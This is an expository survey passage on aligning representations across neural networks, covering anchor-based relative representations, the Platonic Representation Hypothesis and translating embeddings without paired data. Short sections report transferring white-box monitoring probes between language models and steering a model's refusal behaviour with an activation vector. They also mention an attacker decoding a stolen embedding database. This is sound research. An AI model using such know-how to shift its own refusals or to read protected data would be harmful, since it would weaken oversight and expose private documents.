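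A relative representation has one number per anchor, so models of different widths get lists of equal length. Like a fitted map, the method needs corresponding inputs for each model, but these don't have to be identical. For models of different languages, Moschella and colleagues used reviews and their translations. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) distinguishes alignment methods that place each model's activations in a shared space independently, as this one does, from those that use a map between two particular models.

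### Which differences the cosines remove

Cosines depend only on angles, so rotation and uniform rescaling leave them unchanged. The table lists several changes applied to every point in model A, including the anchors.

| Change | "Car" relative to "cat" and "dog" |
|---|---|
| None | (−0.6, 0) |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (−0.6, 0) |
| Doubling both coordinates | (−0.6, 0) |
| Doubling the first coordinate only | (−0.83, −0.58) |
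| Adding the first coordinate to the second (a shear) | (−0.45, −0.20) |
| Adding (1, 0) to every point (a shift) | (0.45, 0.71) |

Centring undoes the shift. Moschella and colleagues relied on the networks' own normalization layers for this, while *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2024) added centring as a separate step.

Cosines also discard the length of each activation, so (1, 0) and (3, 0) get the same description. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) object that length can carry useful information, such as how confident the network is. They also note that very short activations have unstable directions. The step from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) is tiny, but it turns the vector by 90 degrees.

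A latent vector's length often matters little for classification. If a softmax layer has no bias terms, doubling its input doubles every logit, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. Maiorca and colleagues found that rescaling activations in the inner layers of RoBERTa, a text transformer, also had little effect on its performance.

### Connecting parts that never trained together

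In the first test, relative representations raised the average cosine between FastText and Word2Vec vectors to 0.86. Moschella and colleagues also checked whether they could use a word's relative representation in one set to find the same word in the other. They measured this by *mean reciprocal rank*, which is 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The scores were 0.94 and 0.98 in the two directions, compared with 0.00 for raw vectors.

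A high cosine between relative representations is weaker evidence than these ranks. For two image transformers on CIFAR-10, the average cosine was 0.97, but the mean reciprocal rank was only about 0.3. If all the relative representations in a model resemble one another, even mismatched images will have a high cosine.

The other experiments connected an *encoder*, which turns inputs into activations, to a decoder or classifier trained with a different encoder. For image reconstruction, Moschella and colleagues trained each autoencoder five times from different seeds and swapped encoders and decoders between the runs. In the relative versions, the decoders and classifiers were trained on relative representations from the start. The first row of the table gives the reconstruction error, where lower is better. The other rows give F1, an accuracy-like score where 100 is perfect.

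| Task | Raw, own encoder | Raw, other encoder | Relative, own encoder | Relative, other encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding images, average of four data sets | 1.58 | 100.56 | 2.78 | 8.16 |
| Sorting questions by type, average over text models | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Judging reviews, English classifier with Spanish encoder | 91.5 | 43.7 | 90.1 | 82.8 |
| Sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, two image transformers | 80.9 | 0.07 | 78.9 | 44.7 |

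With raw activations, the exchanged parts performed about as poorly as guessing. Relative representations recovered much of the performance without further training, although they did slightly worse than raw activations when the parts were not exchanged. Performance dropped most after an exchange on the photographs, where the classifier has to make fine distinctions. The drop also depended on which parts were paired. The English review classifier scored only 65.7 with a Japanese encoder.

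### How many anchors, and which ones

Using too few anchors loses information, and repeating an anchor doesn't restore it. With "cat" as the only anchor in model A, the points (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both become 0.8. In general, if part of an activation is perpendicular to all the anchors, the cosines don't determine that part's direction.

Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors when they kept an image encoder fixed. Adding anchors didn't always help when they trained a network on relative representations from the start, and some of those runs collapsed.

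Random anchors worked about as well as carefully chosen ones. The mean reciprocal rank from FastText to Word2Vec was 0.94 whether the anchor words were chosen at random, spread as far apart as possible, or taken from near the centres of clusters. Restricting the choice to 1,000 frequent words lowered it to 0.84, probably because those words cover less of the space. The anchors can also come from a different kind of text. When Wikipedia sentences replaced translated reviews as anchors, the Spanish encoder's score fell only from 82.8 to 78.5.

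### Do training runs differ only in ways that keep angles?

Moschella and colleagues assume that the spaces of independently trained networks differ by a map that preserves angles. If this were exactly true, cosines would match perfectly for every pair of networks. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *From Bricks to Bridges*, tested the assumption by replacing cosines with three kinds of distance:

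- Euclidean distance survives rotations and shifts but not rescaling.
- L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. It survives shifts and reordered axes, but most rotations change it.
- L∞ distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, and it survives the same changes as L1.

In comparisons of autoencoders trained from different seeds, and of pretrained image and text models, the similarity measure that made the networks look most alike varied with the architecture and the data, even when the networks being compared differed only in seed. Angle-preserving maps therefore do not always describe how training runs differ.

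The remedy is to use all four measures together. Each list of similarities or distances passes through its own small learned layer, and the results are added. These layers train with the classifier on one network and then stay fixed when the classifier is applied to another. The table shows accuracy on the second network.

| Encoder and task | Cosine | Euclidean | L1 | L∞ | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
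| Graph network, Cora (linked research papers) | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| ALBERT text model, question types | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/32 image transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RexNet image network with a transformer's classifier, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The combination helped a great deal on the graph network, where the exchanged parts did as well as the originals. In most other cases it gained a few points or none, and for RexNet it did worse than cosines alone. Cannistraci and colleagues raised the RexNet result to 0.75 by retraining a layer that sets the weight of each measure, but this means that each new pair needs training.

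When the difference between two activations spreads over hundreds of coordinates, the L1 distance is usually close to a fixed multiple of the Euclidean distance, whichever axes one uses. The good L1 result for ALBERT therefore doesn't show that text models share axes.

Angles are nearly preserved between some pairs of networks but not others, as the fitted rotations in the previous section also suggested.

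### Transformers whose activations fill a narrow cone

In many transformers, all activations point in roughly the same direction, so cosines barely distinguish one activation from another. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Centring them by subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Centring doesn't correct for activations varying more in some directions than in others.

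Svendsen and colleagues therefore replaced the cosine with a *whitened inner product*:

*s*(*x*, *a*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula resembles the causal inner product, except that the covariance comes from activations and not from the vocabulary. If we apply an invertible matrix *A* and a shift to every activation, *x* − μ becomes *A*(*x* − μ) and Σ becomes *A*Σ*A*ᵀ. The matrix then cancels:

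(*x* − μ)ᵀ*A*ᵀ (*A*Σ*A*ᵀ)⁻¹ *A*(*a* − μ) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)

The whitened product is thus unchanged by every affine transformation, including shears and uneven stretching, and it keeps information about length. In practice the invariance is only approximate, because Svendsen and colleagues mix Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix to keep its inverse stable.

An anchor can also be a learned average of many inputs instead of a single input, with the same weights used in every model. Averaging reduces the influence of each input's peculiarities. Training spreads the anchors out and keeps them from pointing in similar directions. In one version, training also brings the descriptions of the same input closer together across several models, excluding the model reserved for the test.

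The main test on language models used each sentence's description in one model to find the same sentence in another. The sentences came from templates, and the models were TinyLlama, Gemma 3 1B and two sizes of GPT-2. With random anchors and cosines, the nearest match was correct 0.3 to 9.9 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. With learned anchors and the whitened product, it was correct 82 to 96 per cent of the time. On product reviews, the score of an English classifier attached to a French encoder improved from 68.6 to 92.0, close to the 93.8 of a classifier trained on the French encoder's raw activations.

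The improved method needs both learned anchors and the whitened product. In image tests, learned anchors hardly helped when used with cosines, and the whitened product often did worse than cosines when the anchors were random. The improved method also needs more data. Its results levelled off at about 5 to 15 matching inputs per dimension, or thousands in total, which would be enough to fit a linear map directly. Svendsen and colleagues compared their method with the original one but not with a fitted map, so it is unclear which would work better.

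### Going back to raw coordinates

Relative representations only work with decoders trained on them. To use ordinary decoders, Maiorca and colleagues convert the relative representation back into the target model's raw coordinates.

In the toy example, "car" has the relative representation (−0.6, 0). To find "car" in model B, we look for a point (*y*₁, *y*₂) whose dot products with B's anchors, (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), are −0.6 and 0. The first condition gives *y*₂ = −0.6. The second is −0.6*y*₁ + 0.8*y*₂ = 0, which gives *y*₁ = −0.8. The point is (−0.8, −0.6), which is where B places "car". With many anchors, the same calculation uses the (pseudo-)inverse of the matrix of anchor activations. The calculation can't recover the vector's original length, so Maiorca and colleagues use a typical length for the target model.

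Recovering a point from its cosines with the anchors is unstable when the anchors are nearly parallel. With anchors at (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), an error of 0.01 in the cosine with the second anchor moves the recovered point by 0.1. Maiorca and colleagues therefore drop anchors that are too similar, repeat the recovery with several different subsets and average the results.

They then attached ordinary classifiers to encoders that the classifiers had not been trained with. On CIFAR-100 with all 100 classes, average accuracy was 62 per cent using similarities to reference inputs and 1 per cent using raw activations, compared with 82 per cent for classifiers kept with their original encoders. For classifying questions by type, the figures were 73, 22 and 87 per cent respectively.

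Maiorca and colleagues translated the activations of Spanish, French and Japanese sentences into an English model's space, where their average cosine with the activations of the matching English sentences was 0.97. This figure is high mostly because the English model's activations lie in a narrow cone, where even different English sentences had an average cosine of 0.93.

The inversion also depends on the assumption about angles. Suppose B is a copy of A with the first axis doubled, and we use plain dot products. An activation at (1, 0) in A has a dot product of 1 with an anchor at (1, 0). In B that anchor is at (2, 0), so the inversion places the activation at 0.5 on the first axis instead of 2. This happens because the inversion transforms the activation by the rule for probes, which matches the rule for activations only for rotations.

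### Large language models

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) applied the idea to directions in Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of ten properties, such as refusal and sentiment, they calculated a difference between mean activations and described it by its cosines with the centred activations of 300 anchor prompts. Descriptions of the same property had an average cosine of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between those models and Gemma. The 0.79 is probably somewhat too high, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that gave the highest agreement.

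They also trained probes on the relative representations of all but one model and tested them on the remaining one. They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.95 without Gemma and 0.74 for Gemma. Some tasks were easy to solve by recognising the type of text. For instance, the toxicity probe had to separate toxic comments from news articles.

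For steering, Kim and Han averaged a property's descriptions across the source models and used the resulting numbers to weight the new model's anchor activations. The weighted sum is a vector in the new model's own space. Taking this sum does not exactly invert the description, because it exaggerates the directions along which the anchors vary most, but the method still worked on Mistral. Changing the refusal vector's strength from −5 to +5 raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on the original data set and by 43 and 46 points on two others, while a random vector had almost no effect.

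Bakker and Louizos (2026) ran the widest test so far in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They wanted to reuse one model's monitoring probe on another model without collecting new labels. They joined the residual-stream activations from all layers into one vector, to avoid having to match layers between models, and measured its angles to 300 or 600 anchors. For each target model, they picked the source probe that had transferred best among the other models. The table shows how much of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own anchor-based probe the transferred probe retained.

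| What the probe predicts | Share that remained |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model will choose | 99.1% |
| Which answer is correct | 90.7% |
| Whether a safety classifier will call the model's reply unsafe | 85.0% |
| Whether the model's solution to a maths problem will be correct | 88.1% |

Raw probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth, did no better than chance.

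The result for correct answers partly repeats the result for chosen answers. On the easiest data set, the models chose correctly 96 per cent of the time, so a probe could score well just by detecting the model's choice. TruthfulQA is a better test because the models were right only 69 per cent of the time on its two-choice questions. The AUROC there fell from 0.89 for the models' own probes to 0.73 for transferred ones. Most of the loss came from Llama 3.2 3B, on which every transferred probe was near chance although the model's own probe worked well.

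Transfer also failed for maths on GPT-OSS-20B, where a transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.79 for the model's own probe. Since a linear probe could detect the property in both cases, the failures must come from differences in how the models represent it relative to the anchors.

Bakker and Louizos hid which anchors corresponded across models and tried to match them using only the distances between anchors. They recovered only 21 per cent of the pairs, yet the probes kept more than 90 per cent of their original AUROC. Matching an anchor with a similar one may therefore work nearly as well as matching it with the correct one.

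A probe trained on a Llama with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the 70-billion-parameter version, the largest model in these tests. A probe trained on the larger model itself reached 0.96. That test covered one data set and two models from the same family, and transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance.

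## Whether models share one relative geometry and whether it fixes meaning

Fitted maps and anchors both depend on two models arranging the same inputs in similar ways. Philosophers argued about such arrangements in the 1980s and 1990s while asking what could make two different brains or networks represent the same thing.

### Meaning as a position in a space

Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are regions in the space of its activations, a view known as *state-space semantics*. On this view, an activation represents red because it lies in the region the network uses for red things, and orange is similar to red because its region is nearby.

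Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that nobody can compare positions in different networks. A network with 3 hidden units and one with 300 have no positions in common. Even if two networks have the same number of hidden units, something has to make the first axis of one correspond to the first axis of the other. If the axes correspond because they mean the same thing, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. The toy models A and B have this problem, since A's "car" has the same coordinates as B's "dog".

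Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) that we should compare distances instead of positions. They list the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlate the two lists. In both A and B, the distances are 0.63 between "cat" and "dog", 1.41 between "dog" and "car", and 1.79 between "cat" and "car", so the correlation is 1. The networks can have different numbers of axes, because each list has one number per pair of inputs.

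Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to name colours from measurements of the light that colour samples reflect at different wavelengths. The networks had different input encodings and numbers of hidden units, but the distances between samples were still strongly correlated across networks. Churchland adopted this result as his reply to Fodor and Lepore. However, all the networks had learned the same colour names, which would push samples with the same name together in each network. The result therefore doesn't show that networks trained on different tasks would also have similar distances between samples.

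Ignoring the coordinates discards little information. Lu and colleagues proved that if two networks give exactly the same similarities for a set of inputs, their activations for those inputs differ only by a rotation.

### What relations leave open

Distances determine which point is which only if the pattern has no symmetries. Seven evenly spaced weekdays on a circle look the same after any of seven rotations, with or without a reflection, so there are 14 equally good ways to assign the names to the points. If we know which point is Monday, two ways remain, and if we also know which is Tuesday, only one does. Points for other words can also break the symmetry. Adding a point for "weekend", equally close to Saturday and Sunday, leaves two assignments, and then adding one for "church", closer to Sunday than to Saturday, leaves one.

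An old puzzle about colour has the same form. If hues were spaced evenly on a circle, reflecting the circle could swap red with green without changing any of the distances between hues. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this difficulty because they knew which activation came from which colour sample. Maiorca makes the general point that such correspondences break the symmetry between incompatible coordinate systems.

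Even a pattern of distances without symmetries doesn't determine what the points represent. Three sounds in an audio network could be the same distances apart as "cat", "dog" and "car". In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this kind of objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure, so we learn almost nothing from knowing the structure alone.

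Something else must therefore connect the points to the world, such as the inputs that cause them or the behaviour they lead to. A language model's embedding table and unembedding connect its activations to words, but distances between activations can't determine whether those words in turn connect the model to actual cats.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Laakso and Cottrell's networks all did the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much broader claim that networks with different objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and larger models supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

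Their main measure compares neighbours. For each picture in a captioned set, it finds the ten closest pictures in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the picture scores 0.3, and the final score is the average over all the pictures. With the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures they used, random neighbours would score about 0.01.

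Among 78 vision models, those that solved more visual tasks had neighbours more similar to one another's. The overlap between vision and language models' neighbours rose steadily with the language model's ability to predict text. But the highest overlap score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They also gave an argument for why convergence should happen. Suppose a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of two activations approaches, up to a constant,

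log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of seeing *a* and *b* together. If the beach and the sea each appear in 1 per cent of events and together in 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text. Both models then learn the same dot products, so by the result of Lu and colleagues their activations differ only by a rotation.

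Huh and colleagues found some support for this in colours. They computed an arrangement of colours from how often pairs of colours occur together in photographs, and it roughly matched both the arrangement in language models and human judgements of similarity.

Real captions don't satisfy the assumption, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They found that longer captions improved the match. They also expect less convergence in systems built for a narrow purpose.

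### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they represent. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. Scores such as CKA, which compare all the similarities at once, rise with the number of axes even for unrelated activations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best score is more likely to be high by chance.

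Their correction shuffles the captions so that each picture has a random one, then repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles, they take a threshold τ that random pairings rarely exceed and rescale the real score *s*:

calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

Scores below the threshold τ become zero. A small model with a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25 gets 0.20, while a larger model with a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 gets 0.17. The larger model looked more similar only because its chance level was higher.

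Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of neighbours and inputs but not on the number of axes. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this the *Aristotelian* Representation Hypothesis, since Aristotle was Plato's student and wrote about relations between things.

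Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticized this reanalysis in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They showed that calibrating the best score over all layers can remove a real trend, because the threshold depends mostly on the layer whose activations spread over the most directions, which may not be the layer with the best score. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared layers fixed in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction in all four model families. So we don't yet know whether similarity in the overall geometry increases with model size.

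The neighbour trend is also less secure than it looked. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing activations. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend also reversed. They don't explain why, but outlier dimensions are a plausible cause.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

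The meaning of "nearest neighbour" depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. Among 1,000 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be any other car, so the two models can easily agree. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found this kind of disagreement in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Using each item's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. The overlap expected by chance in the larger set is below one in a million, so the result is still well above chance, but the models disagree on almost every close neighbour. With the number of neighbours set at 1 per cent of all items, the overlap stayed about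 the same as the set grew.

Part of the fall in overlap is expected, because a fixed number of neighbours tests finer distinctions in a larger set, so comparing different kinds of model pairs is more informative. Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384. Each doubling reduced the overlap by about a third for pairs of a vision and a language model, by about 14 per cent for two vision models, and by less than 1 per cent for two copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. For unrelated models, each doubling would halve the overlap. Two training runs of one language model therefore share fine distinctions that a vision model and a language model don't.

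Short captions only partly explain the imperfect match between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for labelled photographs, and the match stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they compared how models order the distances between all pairs of photographs, vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement found between vision models. Their agreement was highest when only the three directions along which the activations vary most were kept, with a correlation of 0.75, and fell to 0.55 when all directions were used. Models of the same kind evidently represent fine detail consistently, but the two kinds organise it differently.

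The trend also has not continued for newer language models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. They score higher than the models in the original study but do not match vision models more closely. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting text.

### What would count as convergence

The geometries of two models can match by one criterion but not by a stricter one. Suppose the distances AB, BC and AC between three inputs are 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 1, 5 and 5.5 in another. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, and the distances rank in the same order, but multiplying one model's distances by a single number cannot make them equal the other's. Shi and colleagues arrange such criteria by strength and argue that much of the dispute over shared geometry comes from studies using different ones.

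Yao and colleagues make the more basic objection that "models converge" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences between representations count as mere redescription. If any invertible linear map is allowed, the claim is nearly trivial for wide models and few inputs, as Kornblith's result on similarity scores implies. If distances must match exactly, it is false for almost any two models of different widths. The answer also depends on the inputs, because two models may agree on Wikipedia pictures and differ on X-rays.

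The criticism applies to the slogan but less to the later studies, which specify what they compare. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates two distinctions that earlier comparisons had mixed together: whether a score is local or global, and whether it compares links or distances. It uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, as a global counterpart to neighbour overlap. Larger models agreed more on both neighbours and tree links, but this trend weakened as the test required stricter agreement in the lengths of the shared links.

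However, the tree is less global than it may seem, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the models shared. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but there was no clear evidence that they increased with model size.

Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting, two models with different training objectives learn the same relations but stretch the distances differently. This doesn't explain the differences between the real vision and language models, where allowing the best possible stretching accounted for only about 0.1 per cent more of the difference in distances than a straight-line fit did.

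Even two runs of the same model may not produce the same distances in latent space. A linear autoencoder compresses its input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another. The coordinates in between can undergo any invertible change without affecting the output, as long as the second matrix compensates, so the function the model computes doesn't determine the distances. When Shi and colleagues trained such models without weight decay, the starting weights determined how the space was stretched, and distances didn't match in any of 48 pairs of runs, however much data the models had. With weight decay, distances matched reliably from about 4,000 examples.

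### Translating words without a dictionary

All these comparisons use known pairs of pictures and captions. A harder test is to hide the pairings and try to match two spaces by their shape alone.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues did this for words in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). They looked for a rotation that would lay one language's word vectors over a separate set from another language. To find it, they trained a network, called a *discriminator*, to tell the rotated vectors from the other language's vectors, and adjusted the rotation until the discriminator could no longer do so. They then used words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a rough dictionary and fitted a better rotation to it with Procrustes. The top-ranked translation was correct about 82 per cent of the time from English to Spanish and about a third of the time from English to Chinese.

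Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić found in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) that this approach did much worse when the texts in the two languages covered different subjects, when different algorithms had produced the word vectors, and for some languages with many word endings. Giving the method words spelled the same in both languages made it more reliable, so even a few weak correspondences help a great deal.

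### Translating whole texts without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea to text encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector. This is harder than translating words, because there is no fixed vocabulary and the two collections have no texts in common. Their method, *vec2vec*, passes a vector from the first encoder through a small network into a shared space, and through another into the second encoder's space. Training combines four goals:

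- **Matching the target.** Discriminators should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, both in the shared space and in the target space.
- **Reconstruction.** A vector sent into the shared space and back to its own space should return unchanged.
- **Round trips.** A vector translated into the other space and back should also return unchanged.
- **Preserving similarities.** The dot products between texts should stay about the same after translation.

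None of the goals requires a pair of matching vectors. Round trips alone would allow any reversible scrambling, including one that swapped sport with cooking. Preserving dot products rules out most of these and leaves something close to a rotation. Matching the target then selects a rotation that aligns one cloud of vectors with the other.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per encoder, all from one collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. In the test, a translation counted as correct if the translated vector was closer to the right text's vector than to that of any other text in a set of 8,192. The table shows how often this happened for some of the encoder pairs. "Doing nothing" means using the first encoder's vector without translating it.

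| Translation | Doing nothing | vec2vec | vec2vec on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| Stella to GTR | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| GTE to E5 | 100% | 99% | 54% |

The last row is not evidence of translation, because the raw vectors of GTE, E5 and Stella already match almost perfectly. All three models are built on BERT, an older language model, and presumably still share the coordinate frame of a common starting point, as fine-tuned copies of a model often do. Pairs of these models account for 6 of the 20 translations that Jha and colleagues report. In the other 14, the untranslated vectors were useless for finding the right text, while vec2vec found it 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

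These percentages are more informative than the cosines the paper emphasises. From GTR to GTE, vec2vec's translations had an average cosine of 0.87 with the correct vectors, but a comparison method reached 0.85 while almost never finding the right text. On medical records, the GTR-to-E5 translator had an average cosine of 0.82 although it was right only 1 per cent of the time.

Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs for each pair. In *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), a simpler method repeats their main experiment without discriminators:

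1. Sort each encoder's vectors into clusters and calculate the centre of each cluster.
2. Calculate the cosines between the centres within each space, and look for the matching of centres that makes the two tables of cosines agree best.
3. Use the matched centres as anchors, and pair each text in the first space with the average of the texts in the second space that have the most similar descriptions.
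4. Fit a rotation to these artificial pairs, then find new pairs with the rotated vectors and repeat.

The toy models illustrate the second step. For each possible matching, we multiply the cosine of every pair of words in A by the cosine of the matched pair in B and add up the three products. The correct matching gives 0.64 + 0.36 + 0 = 1. Every other matching gives less than 1; swapping "cat" and "dog", for example, gives 0.64. We can therefore use A to recover the names of B's points without knowing any of them in advance.

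A single round of clustering and matching often fails with real encoders, so Dar combines the results of several rounds. The method needs 60,000 texts instead of 2 million and runs on an ordinary processor. Using a linear map close to a rotation, it matched or exceeded vec2vec's accuracy, which suggests that these encoders differ mainly in their choice of axes.

### What success without pairs implies

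Matching without pairs can work only if the two spaces have a similar shape and that shape has few symmetries. If the cloud of target vectors were its own mirror image, reflecting every translation, and undoing the reflection on the way back, would satisfy all four of vec2vec's goals equally well. Nothing in training would favor the right translation, just as we can't tell from distances alone which point on the circle is Monday.

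Picking the best of several runs weakens this inference, because a symmetric pattern would also produce the right match some of the time. Dar's method is better evidence because it chooses between candidate matchings by how well the tables of cosines agree, without checking whether the translations are correct. He reports that it works reliably.

These results answer much of Fodor and Lepore's objection. For these encoders, a text's relations to other texts are enough to find its counterpart in another space, without shared axes or a list of correspondences. But the results don't show that relations alone fix meaning. Jha and colleagues imagine an attacker who steals a database of vectors from an unknown encoder and translates them into the space of a second encoder, which the attacker can run on any text. Running it shows where different texts fall in that space, so the attacker can learn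 what the hidden documents are about. If both encoders were unknown, the attacker could match two databases of vectors without learning what any document said.

### Models trained on different data

The encoders in these experiments were trained on different data, but they had all learned to place English texts with similar meanings close together. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same objective and kind of input. The passages used to fit each translator also came from a single collection. Using one collection helps because both methods rely on how common each topic is as well as on the distances between topics. If half the texts in one database were about football and the other database had none, the clusters would not match properly.

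The poor results on medical records have two possible explanations. The encoders may arrange medical texts differently, or they may arrange them similarly in directions that the translator never learned because it was trained only on search queries and Wikipedia answers. Fitted maps fail in the second way when the fitting data leave out the relevant inputs. To distinguish these explanations, one could fit a map on paired medical records and test it on new ones. If it worked well, that would mean the encoders share the geometry and the translator failed to learn it.

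Success has also been limited outside text encoders. Koepke and colleagues note that Schnaus and colleagues matched vision and language models without paired examples, but only on image sets with about 100 classes. Since the two kinds of model agree mainly on broad categories, matching millions of individual pictures to their captions should be far harder. Bakker and Louizos could also match only a minority of their anchors across language models using distances alone.
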